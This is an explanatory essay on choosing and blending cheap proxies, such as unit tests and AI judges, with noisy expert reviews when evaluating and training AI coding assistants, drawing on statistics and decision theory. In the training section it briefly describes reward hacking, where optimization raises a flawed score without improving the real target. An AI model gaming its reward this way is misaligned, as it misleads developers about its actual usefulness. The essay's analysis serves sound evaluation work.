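# When a noisy but more valid measurement should replace a cheap proxy in AI objectives

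## Targets, proxies and the two kinds of measurement error

People who build AI systems usually cannot directly measure what they want more of. A company that sells a coding assistant, for example, wants it to be useful to programmers, but can only estimate usefulness through proxies. Very often it can choose between a cheap, consistent proxy that leaves out part of the goal and an expensive, noisy one that comes closer to it. The company has to decide which to rely on when it compares versions of the assistant, picks one to release or trains the next, and whether a mixture of the two would work better.

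Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the statistical side of this problem to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of one quantity but judged it unusable because nobody knew how the errors were distributed. That obstacle remains, and AI adds another, because a system in training can change in ways that exploit the errors in its score.

### A coding assistant and its two graders

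Suppose the assistant receives a bug report and writes a patch, a proposed change to a program's code. Grading the patch with automated tests takes little effort. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects, counts a patch as correct if the tests that failed before the change now pass and those that passed before still pass. Asking the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, takes more effort.

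METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two graders on the same work. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for inclusion.) METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects and gave them 296 AI-written patches to review, without saying whether a person or a model had written each one. On average, the models' pass rates on the tests were 24 percentage points higher than the rates at which maintainers accepted their patches. Some of the refused patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the bug, or broke something else, despite passing every test.

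The maintainers' judgments also contained error. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR corrected for this by dividing the acceptance rates by 68%, which gives the 24-point gap; without the correction, the gap is 35 points. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the refusals were close calls. But chance probably does not explain the whole shortfall, because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and were looking at old issues.

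Expert judgment also takes a lot of time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that for each task in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers spent more than 40 hours specifying what would make a patch acceptable in their project. With 150 tasks, that comes to over 6,000 hours.

### Noise and bias

The *target* is what one wants more of, in this example real usefulness to the programmer, and nobody observes it without error. A *proxy*, such as the tests, is a cheap, precise measure that tracks the target but differs from it systematically. A *valid measure*, such as the maintainers' reviews, is right about the target on average, or much closer to right than the proxy, but it is expensive and noisy.

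*Noise* is error that varies randomly with each measurement, so it averages out over repetitions. If a second maintainer reviews the same patches, or the first reviews them again a month later, some verdicts will change. *Bias*, or persistent error, stays the same when the measurement is repeated, though it may differ between patches or assistants.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains a clear case of bias. The tests for one task import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails on every run. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The most common flaw was tests that required particular implementation details. Tests can also accept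 wrong solutions. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, and in 9.4% of its tasks the fault they named most often was thin tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

Social scientists call systematic error a problem of *validity* and random error a problem of *reliability*, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes from measurement theory. By these definitions, a test suite is highly reliable but only partly valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists content validity as one component of validity, which is whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it is meant to capture or only a subset that is easy to measure. Tests fall short on this component because they check whether code works but not whether anyone would want to maintain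 it.

Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that human judgments may be invalid. In research on text generation, annotators have often rated different things under the same name because the instructions were vague and the criteria undefined. Averaging a thousand reviews reduces noise but not any bias the reviewers share. The calculations below assume that this shared bias is negligible, an assumption that needs checking in any real case.

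AI work often uses two other instruments, judges and reward models. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade outputs in place of a person. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two outputs people will prefer from preference labels, which are records of such choices, and its scores then guide training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form, in which the predicted probability that output 1 is preferred to output 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' scores. Judges and reward models are usually proxies in the sense above, because they are cheap to run and their biases, such as favoring long answers, persist from one run to the next.

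### Which measure, or how much of each?

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a yes-or-no statistical test for deciding whether one measure, a judge, may replace another, human annotators. The test takes several human labels for each item (three, for instance), replaces one with the judge's label, and passes the judge if agreement within the panel falls by no more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases under the default prompt.

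Deciding whether to hire annotators at all requires a yes-or-no answer, but relying on that answer to decide how to use scores already collected discards useful information. The scores of a judge that narrowly fails still carry information about the target, and existing human labels still have some value when a judge passes.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) addresses the same dilemma in online experiments. A subscription service's main goal, or "north star", is retention. Most product changes have effects on retention that are too small to detect, but their effects on engagement are easier to see. Chou proposes a weighted average of the two metrics, giving more weight to retention as the experiment grows.

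Averaging the test and review scores can give a more accurate measure than either alone. Suppose the coding assistant is scored from 0 to 100. The tests have negligible noise, but their bias is drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation b = 2 points, so their error variance is 2² = 4. A single review has noise with standard deviation s = 10 points, so the average of n independent reviews has an error variance of 100/n. One review is therefore far less accurate than the tests, while 25 reviews match them with a variance of 4. The errors of the two measures are unrelated and partly cancel, so an equal-weight average of the test score and the 25-review average has a variance of ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 2. This is half the variance of either measure alone, and it requires no further tests or reviews.

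Such a weighted combination, used as one score, is a *blend*. With weight w on the average review and 1 − w on the tests, its error variance is

w² · s²/n + (1 − w)² · b²

and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = b² / (b² + s²/n).

| Reviews (n) | Variance, tests alone | Variance, reviews alone | Best weight on reviews | Variance, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
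| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Multiplying top and bottom by n/b² turns the weight into n / (n + s²/b²), which here is n / (n + 25). The tests count for as much as 25 reviews, however many real reviews there are. A developer who uses the tests alone until the 25th review and the reviews alone from then on discards information equivalent to 25 reviews when switching. By 400 reviews the loss hardly matters, and dropping the tests from the score is a reasonable simplification.

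The result assumes, among other things, that the gap between proxy and target has a mean of zero. METR's tests overstated acceptance by 24 points on average. A developer who knows this can subtract the 24 points, and b then describes only how much the gap varies between assistants. Without that correction, the proxy has a mean squared error of 24² + 4 = 580 and is worth less than a fifth of one review.

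The blend is also best only on average across assistants. For an assistant whose test score is 6 points too high, the equal-weight blend with 25 reviews has a mean squared error of 10, against 4 for the reviews alone. If the biases are normally distributed, the blend does worse than the reviews for about one assistant in twelve, and there is no way to tell which ones from the test score.

Noise of 10 points per review is also optimistic if reviewers only accept or reject. A verdict that is "accept" 68% of the time has a standard deviation of about 47 points, so matching the accuracy of tests with b = 2 would require averaging about 540 verdicts.

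Clemen surveyed more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, with simple averages often doing as well as elaborate weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) helps explain why simple averages do so well. If the forecasts are unbiased and their error variances and correlations are known, the best combination has a variance no higher than that of any single forecast. But in practice the weights have to be estimated, which adds variance, sometimes enough to make the "optimal" combination worse than an equal-weight average or even one of the original forecasts.

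Some AI benchmarks already combine different kinds of measurement. In FrontierCode, a patch scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of criteria, including tests and a judge's marks for code quality. The weights reflect the maintainers' sense of what matters, not the size of the error in each component.

### Estimating, choosing and training

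The formula above is for *estimating* how good one assistant is. Developers also use scores to *choose* among candidates and to *train* systems, and the best weights for one use may be wrong for another.

When choosing between assistants, an error common to all of them does no harm, so the ranking is still right if the tests overstate every assistant by 24 points. Errors that differ between assistants do more harm than before, because the top score tends to go to an assistant whose error is in its favor. Suppose a hundred assistants are equally good and the tests' bias varies among them with the same standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's test score will overstate its quality by about 5 points on average. Choosing by 25 reviews of each assistant would produce a winner just as overrated, but 25 new reviews of that winner would expose the mistake, whereas rerunning the tests would repeat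 it.

The best weights also depend on the decision rule. Chou considers a company that launches a change only if the blend is significantly above zero. At the 5% level, Chou's approximate formula for the best weights multiplies the noise variance by about 3.7, which moves weight toward the more precise metric.

Training changes the system itself until it produces outputs that score well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective as the average score from the reward model minus a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed and grows as the trained model comes to favor outputs that the starting model rarely produced.

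KL divergence also measures *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard someone selects or trains a system to score well. For *best-of-n*, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. That is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 and 3.2 nats for the best of 64.

A reward model can be valid enough to choose good outputs and still be a poor training signal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 outputs. They then trained a language model against 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Benchmark accuracy helped identify the poor reward models but did not separate the decent from the good, and some top scorers gave little improvement because they derived from a different base model than the one in training.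 Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train a system extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the system is likely to produce.

Persistent errors cause the other problem. Training finds outputs that score highly because their scores are wrong, along with the good ones. Raising the score this way without raising the target is *reward hacking*. In the calculation above, b no longer stays at 2 points, because the outputs have drifted away from those on which it was measured. In a post on the mathematics of such over-optimization, based on its work with models like GPT-3, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Applying the same pressure with best-of-n would require drawing about 60,000 outputs for every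 one kept.

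## What an extra measurement is worth before paying for it

A blend uses measurements that a developer already has. New reviews cost money, and the developer has to decide whether to buy them before seeing the results. Suppose the company behind the coding assistant has test scores for two versions, A and B, and will release one of them. It can release the higher-scoring version now, or first pay maintainers to review patches from both. The reviews improve the outcome only if they change which version the company releases; otherwise, it has paid only for more confidence in the choice it would have made anyway.

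### Perfect and partial information

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) considers how much a contractor preparing a sealed bid should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The *expected value of perfect information* is the contractor's expected profit when choosing a bid after learning the lowest rival bid, minus the expected profit from the best bid made without knowing it.

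Real measurements leave some doubt, so the more useful quantity is the *expected value of sample information*. If a is the action, θ the unknown state of the world, u(a, θ) the payoff and y the result of the measurement, it is

E_y[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | y] ] − max_a E[u(a, θ)].

The first term is the average payoff from choosing after seeing y, and the second is the payoff from choosing now. If the same action is best for every possible y, the two terms are equal and the measurement is worth nothing, however accurate it is. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) developed this kind of analysis for practical sampling problems.

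Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, points out that the expected value of information is also the highest price worth paying for it, for someone who values each extra dollar equally. This value can never exceed the value of perfect information. In an example Ponssard takes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's book, an experiment is worth 25.25 and perfect information is worth 70.

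That ceiling is often easy to calculate, and it can rule out a study before anyone designs it. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) calculates it for a trial of three inhaler treatments in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. With a year of healthy life valued at 50,000 Canadian dollars, the single inhaler was the best choice in 80% of resamplings of the data. Removing all remaining doubt would be worth about $1,000 per patient, so no further trial could be worth more than that for each patient whose treatment depended on it.

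### Two versions and one review

A short formula covers the choice between two systems, A and B. Let D be how much better A is than B on the target, and suppose the company's belief about D is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ. Without further measurement, the company releases A if m is positive and B otherwise.

A review of both versions gives an unbiased reading of D with noise variance s². Afterwards the company will have an updated estimate, M, and will release the version that M favors. It cannot know M in advance, but it can work out how M is distributed. The mean is m, because a company that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it. The standard deviation is d, where

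d² = σ⁴ / (σ² + s²).

The review reduces the variance σ² by d². A noiseless review removes all of the variance, so d = σ, while a very noisy one barely changes the estimate.

Taking the release of B as zero, the company's expected payoff with the review is the average of M over the cases where M is positive, counting the rest as zero:

E[max(M, 0)] = m·Φ(m/d) + d·φ(m/d),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Lee and colleagues call this the unit normal loss integral and trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Without the review, the payoff is m or zero, whichever is larger. Subtracting one from the other, and using the symmetry between A and B, gives

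value = d·ψ(|m|/d), with ψ(u) = φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u)).

*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) states the same result in different notation. The value depends on d, how far the review is likely to move the estimate, and |m|, how far the estimate would have to move to reverse the choice. The function ψ falls fast, from 0.399 at zero to 0.083 at one and 0.008 at two.

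The unit of quality here is the typical difference between two such versions, so σ = 1 before any measurement, and m = 0. A review has noise variance 0.64. With no test scores, d² = 1/1.64, so d is about 0.78 and the review is worth 0.78 × 0.399 = 0.31.

Suppose instead that the company runs the tests first and differences in test score correlate 0.8 with D. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the review has d² = 0.36² / (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.1296 and d = 0.36. If the tests leave the versions tied, the review is worth 0.36 × 0.399 = 0.144. If they put one version ahead by 0.5, then u = 0.5/0.36 = 1.39, ψ(u) = 0.0376 and the review is worth only 0.0135.

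| Test results | Estimated lead | d | Value of one review | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.78 | 0.312 | 0.399 |
| Available | 0 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.239 |
| Available | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.052 | 0.135 |
| Available | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Available | 1 | 0.36 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |

A review is worth about ten times as much at a tie as at a lead of 0.5, though it costs the same. So besides contributing to a blend, the cheap measure can show where the expensive one is worth buying.

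A company can save a lot by buying a review only when the test scores are close. On average, the tests alone are worth 0.319, the review alone 0.312 and the two together 0.350, so adding a review to the tests gains 0.031. If a review costs 0.05 in the same units, always buying one loses about 0.02 per comparison. The company does better to buy one only when the lead in test scores is below about 0.26, the point at which a review is worth exactly its price. It then buys reviews in about a quarter of comparisons, gets three-quarters of the benefit, and gains about 0.01 per comparison after paying for them.

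To express the cost of a review in units of quality, the company has to estimate how much money a slightly more useful assistant is worth over the life of the release. The break-even lead also changes if training changes the outputs being compared.

### Why the first review may be worth almost nothing

When the versions are tied, the first review is worth the most and each later one adds less, but this pattern can fail when one version is clearly ahead. At a lead of 1, the first review is worth 0.0003, the second adds 0.0013 and the third adds 0.0014, after which the additions shrink. Ten reviews together are worth 0.0077, about 26 times as much as one. If each review costs 0.0005, one is not worth buying but a batch of ten is, so a company that considered reviews one at a time would never buy any.

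Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this effect in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024) explains it in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Each action is best over a range of beliefs, so information that cannot move a belief out of its range has no value. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) compares several kinds of signal. For a decision maker who is already confident, the first small amount of information has value under only one of them, a rare signal strong enough to reverse the decision by itself. An example is a security review that usually finds nothing but occasionally finds a vulnerability that would stop the release.

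Whitmeyer also shows that the effect depends on how one measures the amount of information. A small chance of a thorough investigation counts as a small amount, and its value is that chance multiplied by the value of the investigation. If people always acquire the information that best suits their decision, the first small amount has positive value and later amounts never add more than earlier ones. This suggests that a company with many close comparisons and few reviewers may do better to review some of the comparisons thoroughly than to review all of them superficially.

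Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, reach a similar conclusion for choosing the best of many alternatives. When the alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them than to divide the measurements equally, but returns diminish once every alternative has enough measurements. Wang and Powell attribute the low value of the first few measurements to noise so large that a single measurement contains too little information, which fairly describes one accept-or-reject verdict from a maintainer.

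### When one measure is better for every decision

Each of these values applies only to a particular decision. A developer with many decisions ahead might prefer to establish once which measure is better, rather than recalculate each time. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) works out when this is possible. Blackwell defines an experiment as any procedure whose results have a known probability distribution in each possible state of the world. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, any set of expected losses achievable with the other is also achievable with it.

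Nobody can check every decision problem, so Blackwell relates this definition to one that doesn't involve decisions. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if adding randomness to its result, without knowing the true state, can reproduce the distribution of the other's results in every state. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the converse holds when there are two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction. The result is now called the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives streamlined proofs of it.

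Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way. Suppose half of all patches are good. The tests pass every good patch and 30% of the bad ones. A maintainer refuses every bad patch and 30% of the good ones, which is close to the 32% of already merged human patches that METR's maintainers refused. A patch is then good with probability 0.77 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails them. It is good with probability 1 if the maintainer accepts it and 0.23 if the maintainer refuses it.

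For two states and two outcomes, Blackwell's condition is that the more informative experiment must produce probabilities at least as extreme at both ends. Here each measure is more extreme at one end, so neither is better for every decision. A bank that installs a patch only if it is at least 90% sure the patch is good gains nothing from the tests, because a patch that passes is only 77% likely to be good, but it does gain from the maintainer's judgment. A team that discards a patch only if it is less than 10% likely to be good gains from the tests but not from the maintainer's judgment.

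The same problem arises for a precise measure with an unknown bias and an unbiased one with noise. Hansen and Torgersen (1974), in *Comparison of Linear Normal Experiments*, give an exact criterion for normally distributed measurements. Treat the target difference D and the tests' bias as two unknowns. The tests measure their sum with a tiny noise standard deviation ε, and the review measures D alone with noise standard deviation s. Dividing each measure's response to the two unknowns by its noise gives the vectors (1/ε, 1/ε) for the tests and (1/s, 0) for the review. The tests are more informative only if the matrix

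[ 1/ε² − 1/s²  1/ε² ]
[ 1/ε²      1/ε² ]

has no negative eigenvalue, and the review is more informative only if the same holds with all the signs reversed. The determinant is −1/(ε²s²), which is negative in both cases, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. Neither measure is more informative, however small ε is. Adding randomness to a test score cannot take out an unknown bias, and no treatment of the review can recover the precise sum that the tests measure.

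The company can rank the tests against the review if it knows how the bias is distributed and cares only about D. In a single comparison, a normally distributed bias then acts just like noise. The correlation of 0.8 in the example corresponds to a bias variance of 0.5625, slightly less than the review's 0.64. Adding random noise with variance 0.0775 to the test result would make it equivalent to a review, so one run of the tests is better than one review for every decision about D.

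With two reviews the ranking reverses, because their average has a variance of 0.32, while a second run of the tests has the same bias as the first. Blackwell proved that if one experiment is sufficient for another, then n independent repetitions of it are sufficient for n of the other, but repeated test runs are not independent in the required sense. Blackwell's ordering also treats the two measures as alternatives. A single review is worse than the tests for every decision about D, but it is worth 0.144 to a company that has already run the tests and found a tie.

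### What the calculation needs

The values of separate measurements can't simply be added. In the example, the tests alone are worth 0.319 and the review alone is worth 0.312, but the sum exceeds the value of perfect information. Together they are worth much less than that sum because they provide some of the same information.

Two measurements can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Take a version of Howard's bidding problem in which the contractor's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million, independently. Learning the cost before bidding is worth about $10,000, and learning the rival bid about $281,000. Learning both is worth about $302,000, roughly $10,000 more than the two separate values combined. Knowing the cost is worth twice as much to a contractor who already knows the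 rival bid, because the contractor can then tell exactly which jobs would lose money. Anyone budgeting for measurements therefore has to value combinations of them, which soon becomes laborious. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (2010) warns that with hundreds or thousands of items, estimating the value of every measurement can take more resources than making one.

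*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives examples in which a risk-averse decision maker, comparing information from different decision problems, ranks it differently by the price they would pay than by the gain in expected utility. The two rankings agree within a single problem. The short formula assumes normal distributions and two systems. Lee and colleagues derive a longer version for three systems and believe that no closed form exists for the general case, where simulation is the usual method.

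The largest requirement is prior beliefs about the noise of a review, the correlation between proxy and target, and σ, and the answer can be very sensitive to them. In the example, the test result implies a lead of 0.5 for one version if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is really 0.6, the same result implies a lead of 0.375 with more uncertainty, and a review is worth more than six times as much (0.086 instead of 0.0135). A company that trusts its tests too much will therefore also buy too few of the reviews that could correct that mistake. The company can estimate the correlation from past comparisons scored by both tests and reviewers, so some reviews are worth buying to learn about the tests, even if they can't change the current release.

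## How to estimate the bias and noise of each measure

The company needs to know how noisy a review is and how far test scores stray from the target before it can set the weights in a blend or judge whether another review is worth its price. It can't observe the target directly, so it can only study how the measures agree and disagree with each other. What it can learn from these comparisons depends on how the measures' errors arise.

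### Classical, Berkson and differential error

Under *classical error*, a measure equals the truth plus noise that is unrelated to the truth. Repeated reviews of one patch behave roughly like this, with scores scattered around its real quality. Review scores therefore vary more than quality does, and an extreme score is partly luck. If a quarter of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality, a patch that scores 8 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average.

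Under *Berkson error*, the truth equals the measure plus noise that is unrelated to the measure. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that assigned people with missing readings the average for their area, although their real exposures varied around that average. A company does the same when it gives every patch the average review score for patches of its type. A well-calibrated reward model also has this kind of error, because outputs with the same score differ in quality but their average quality matches what the score predicts. Under this kind of error, a score 8 points above average means an expected quality 8 points above average, so shrinking the score toward the average would be a mistake.

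*Differential error* depends on something else, such as which system produced the output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checks a judge for this by comparing its scores with those of three human raters. The judge scored work made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and work made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. Only the 0.18-point difference matters when comparing the two families, and it would favor GPT. The sample was too small to show whether this difference was real (p = 0.07).

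Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) made the same point earlier, in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, about systems that inform decisions on people. A decision informed by a proxy can also change the proxy's error. They reanalyzed an audit of an algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need when selecting patients for a special care program. Among patients outside the program, cost wrongly indicated need in 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%, perhaps because closer supervision raises costs regardless of need.

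In their simulations, a model trained on a proxy that missed 40% of true cases was 51% accurate. Correcting for known error rates and for past selection raised accuracy to 74%, close to the 77% of a model trained on the truth. When the error rates had to be estimated, the corrected model's accuracy fell to 69%. But when the proxy's false-alarm and miss rates were both 20%, the uncorrected model did at least as well as the corrected one (75% against 73%).

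### How noise hides a good proxy

Write a review score as X = T + e, where T is the target and e is classical noise that is also unrelated to the proxy P. The noise adds nothing to the covariance between P and X, which equals the covariance between P and T. It does add to the variance of X, so

corr(P, X) = corr(P, T) × √R, where R = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

R is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the variance in review scores that comes from real differences between items. It equals the correlation between two independent reviews of the same items. Dividing the observed correlation with review scores by √R recovers the correlation with the target. Charles Spearman introduced this step, the *correction for attenuation*, in 1904.

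Suppose that test scores correlate 0.4 with single reviews, and that reviews have a reliability of 0.25. The tests then correlate 0.4 / √0.25 = 0.8 with the target, while a single review correlates 0.5 with it. A second review would correlate 0.25 with the first, which is less than the tests' 0.4. Five or six reviews would have to be averaged to match the tests' correlation with the target. A company that rejected any proxy correlating below 0.5 with its reviewers would therefore reject the better measure.

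Averaging reviews raises the reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R) for k reviews, the Spearman–Brown formula, and the same proxy then looks steadily better:

| Reviews averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation any proxy could show | Correlation the tests show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A developer can easily estimate the ceiling from existing ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) takes the variance of the items' average ratings, subtracts the part due to disagreement among raters, divides by the original variance and takes the square root. Unlike some older formulas, this method allows for items with different numbers of ratings and different amounts of disagreement. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

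The ceiling helps distinguish noisy ratings from a poor model as explanations for a low correlation. One model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings over all recordings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. The lower ceiling means that the ratings of these recordings were noisier. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 for all recordings and 0.56 for the distorted ones, so the model was also worse at predicting the ratings of distorted recordings.

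Correcting for noise sometimes changes little. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a classifier against people's ratings of how safe places look in images. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, yet correcting for noise in the averages raised the classifier's correlation only from 0.262 to 0.355. The classifier would still be a weak proxy even with more raters.

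The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the 0.4 in the example is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the corrected 0.8 is uncertain by 0.2, before counting any uncertainty in the reliability estimate.

### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Agreement between raters shows that they measure the same thing, but that thing may not be the target. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared AI judges with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The largest judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Making the judge 64 times larger improved its agreement with the experts but not with the crowdworkers.

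Noise can't explain the gap. The crowdworkers' averages had a reliability of about 0.83, so correcting for attenuation raises their highest correlation with the judge only from 0.07 to 0.08. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' consistency doesn't rule out a shared bias, because an error that all raters share counts as part of T in the formula for R.

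As an easy check for anyone comparing systems, Narayanan suggests calculating how much of the variance in ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce. A panel can pass this check without being valid, and the experts agreed partly because they saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

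### Repeats, trusted subsets and third measures

Repeating a measurement lets you estimate its noise. If two maintainers independently review the same patches, the covariance between their scores estimates the variance of whatever they both measure, and the remaining variance in their scores is noise. But repetition doesn't help estimate bias. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that repeating a diet questionnaire is enough if its errors are random, but that systematic errors require a reference instrument, such as a food diary, for some of the participants.

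For the coding assistant, the reference is a subset of work with both test scores and reviews. Suppose the company has 50 past versions, each with a test score and the mean score from 25 reviews. Test scores are on average 24 points higher than review scores, as in METR's comparison, and the gap has a variance of 8 across versions. A single review has a noise variance of 100, estimated from disagreement among reviewers, so noise in the mean of 25 reviews accounts for 100/25 = 4 of the gap's variance. The remaining 4 is the variance of the tests' bias, which gives b = 2 in the blend formula.

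This estimate of b² has a standard error of about 1.6. With 10 past versions, the standard error would be about 3.8, and the estimate could easily be negative. Estimating a bias that varies between systems requires many systems, even if the company has many patches for each one.

The subset should also be random. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* simulates a study that replaces scans of abdominal fat with waist measurements whose error is differential. Analyzing only the people with scans gave the right association with insulin resistance when they were chosen at random, but the result was off by 30% when they were chosen for extreme values. The standard correction replaces each waist measurement with the fat level it predicts. Because this correction assumes that the error isn't differential, its result was off by about 75%, compared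 with 25% without correction.

A company that buys reviews only when test scores are close, as the previous section recommends, also needs reviews of some randomly chosen cases. Test scores hardly differ among near-ties, so their correlation with reviews will look too low.

A few cases with known answers can partly substitute for a labeled subset. Guerdan and colleagues show that two known groups, for example patients certain to be healthy and patients certain to be ill, are enough to calculate a yes-or-no proxy's false-alarm and miss rates. The overall rate of illness can replace either group. METR used already merged patches for a similar purpose.

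With three measures whose errors are unrelated, a developer needs no trusted measure at all. Each pair's correlation is then the product of the two measures' correlations with the target, which gives three equations for three unknowns. For the tests the solution is

corr(tests, target)² = corr(tests, reviews) × corr(tests, judge) / corr(reviews, judge).

If the three correlations on the right are 0.40, 0.56 and 0.35, the tests' correlation with the target is √0.64 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a review and 0.7 for the judge. Adding a constant to every score from a measure doesn't change its correlations, so this calculation can't detect an average offset, such as the 24 points.

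### When judges and people make the same mistakes

The three-measure formula fails if measures share errors. Suppose the judge and the reviewers both favor patches with long, confident explanations, and this raises the correlation between them from 0.35 to 0.50. The formula now gives 0.67 for the tests, 0.60 for a review and 0.84 for the judge. It rates the tests, the only measure without the shared error, too low and the other two too high. We can't detect this from the data, because three unknowns can fit these three correlations exactly.

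Correcting for attenuation fails in the same way. The judge's true correlation with the target is 0.7, but dividing the observed correlation of 0.50 by √0.25 gives 1.0.

Judges often share errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judges correlated 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, and both gave scores that were too high. The three-measure formula, which assumes independent errors, would estimate that the judges correlate 0.66 and 0.81 with the target and the human average only 0.42. Either the human ratings were very noisy or the judges shared errors, and these correlations alone can't show which. Repeated human ratings could help. If the human average had a reliability well above 0.42² = 0.18, noise could not explain its low correlation with the judges.

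*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found a similar pattern for healthcare chatbots. Model judges' ratings correlated about 0.40 with each other and 0.13 with people's ratings, which the paper attributes to a standard of quality shared by the models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that averaging several judges, or reporting how well they agree, does not correct such shared biases. In that study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

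If the shared error comes from something measurable, such as length, a developer can calculate the correlations between measures using only outputs of similar length. This removes the error if length is unrelated to quality. Error from a confident tone is harder to remove because tone is harder to measure.

### Several AI labels and no trusted ones

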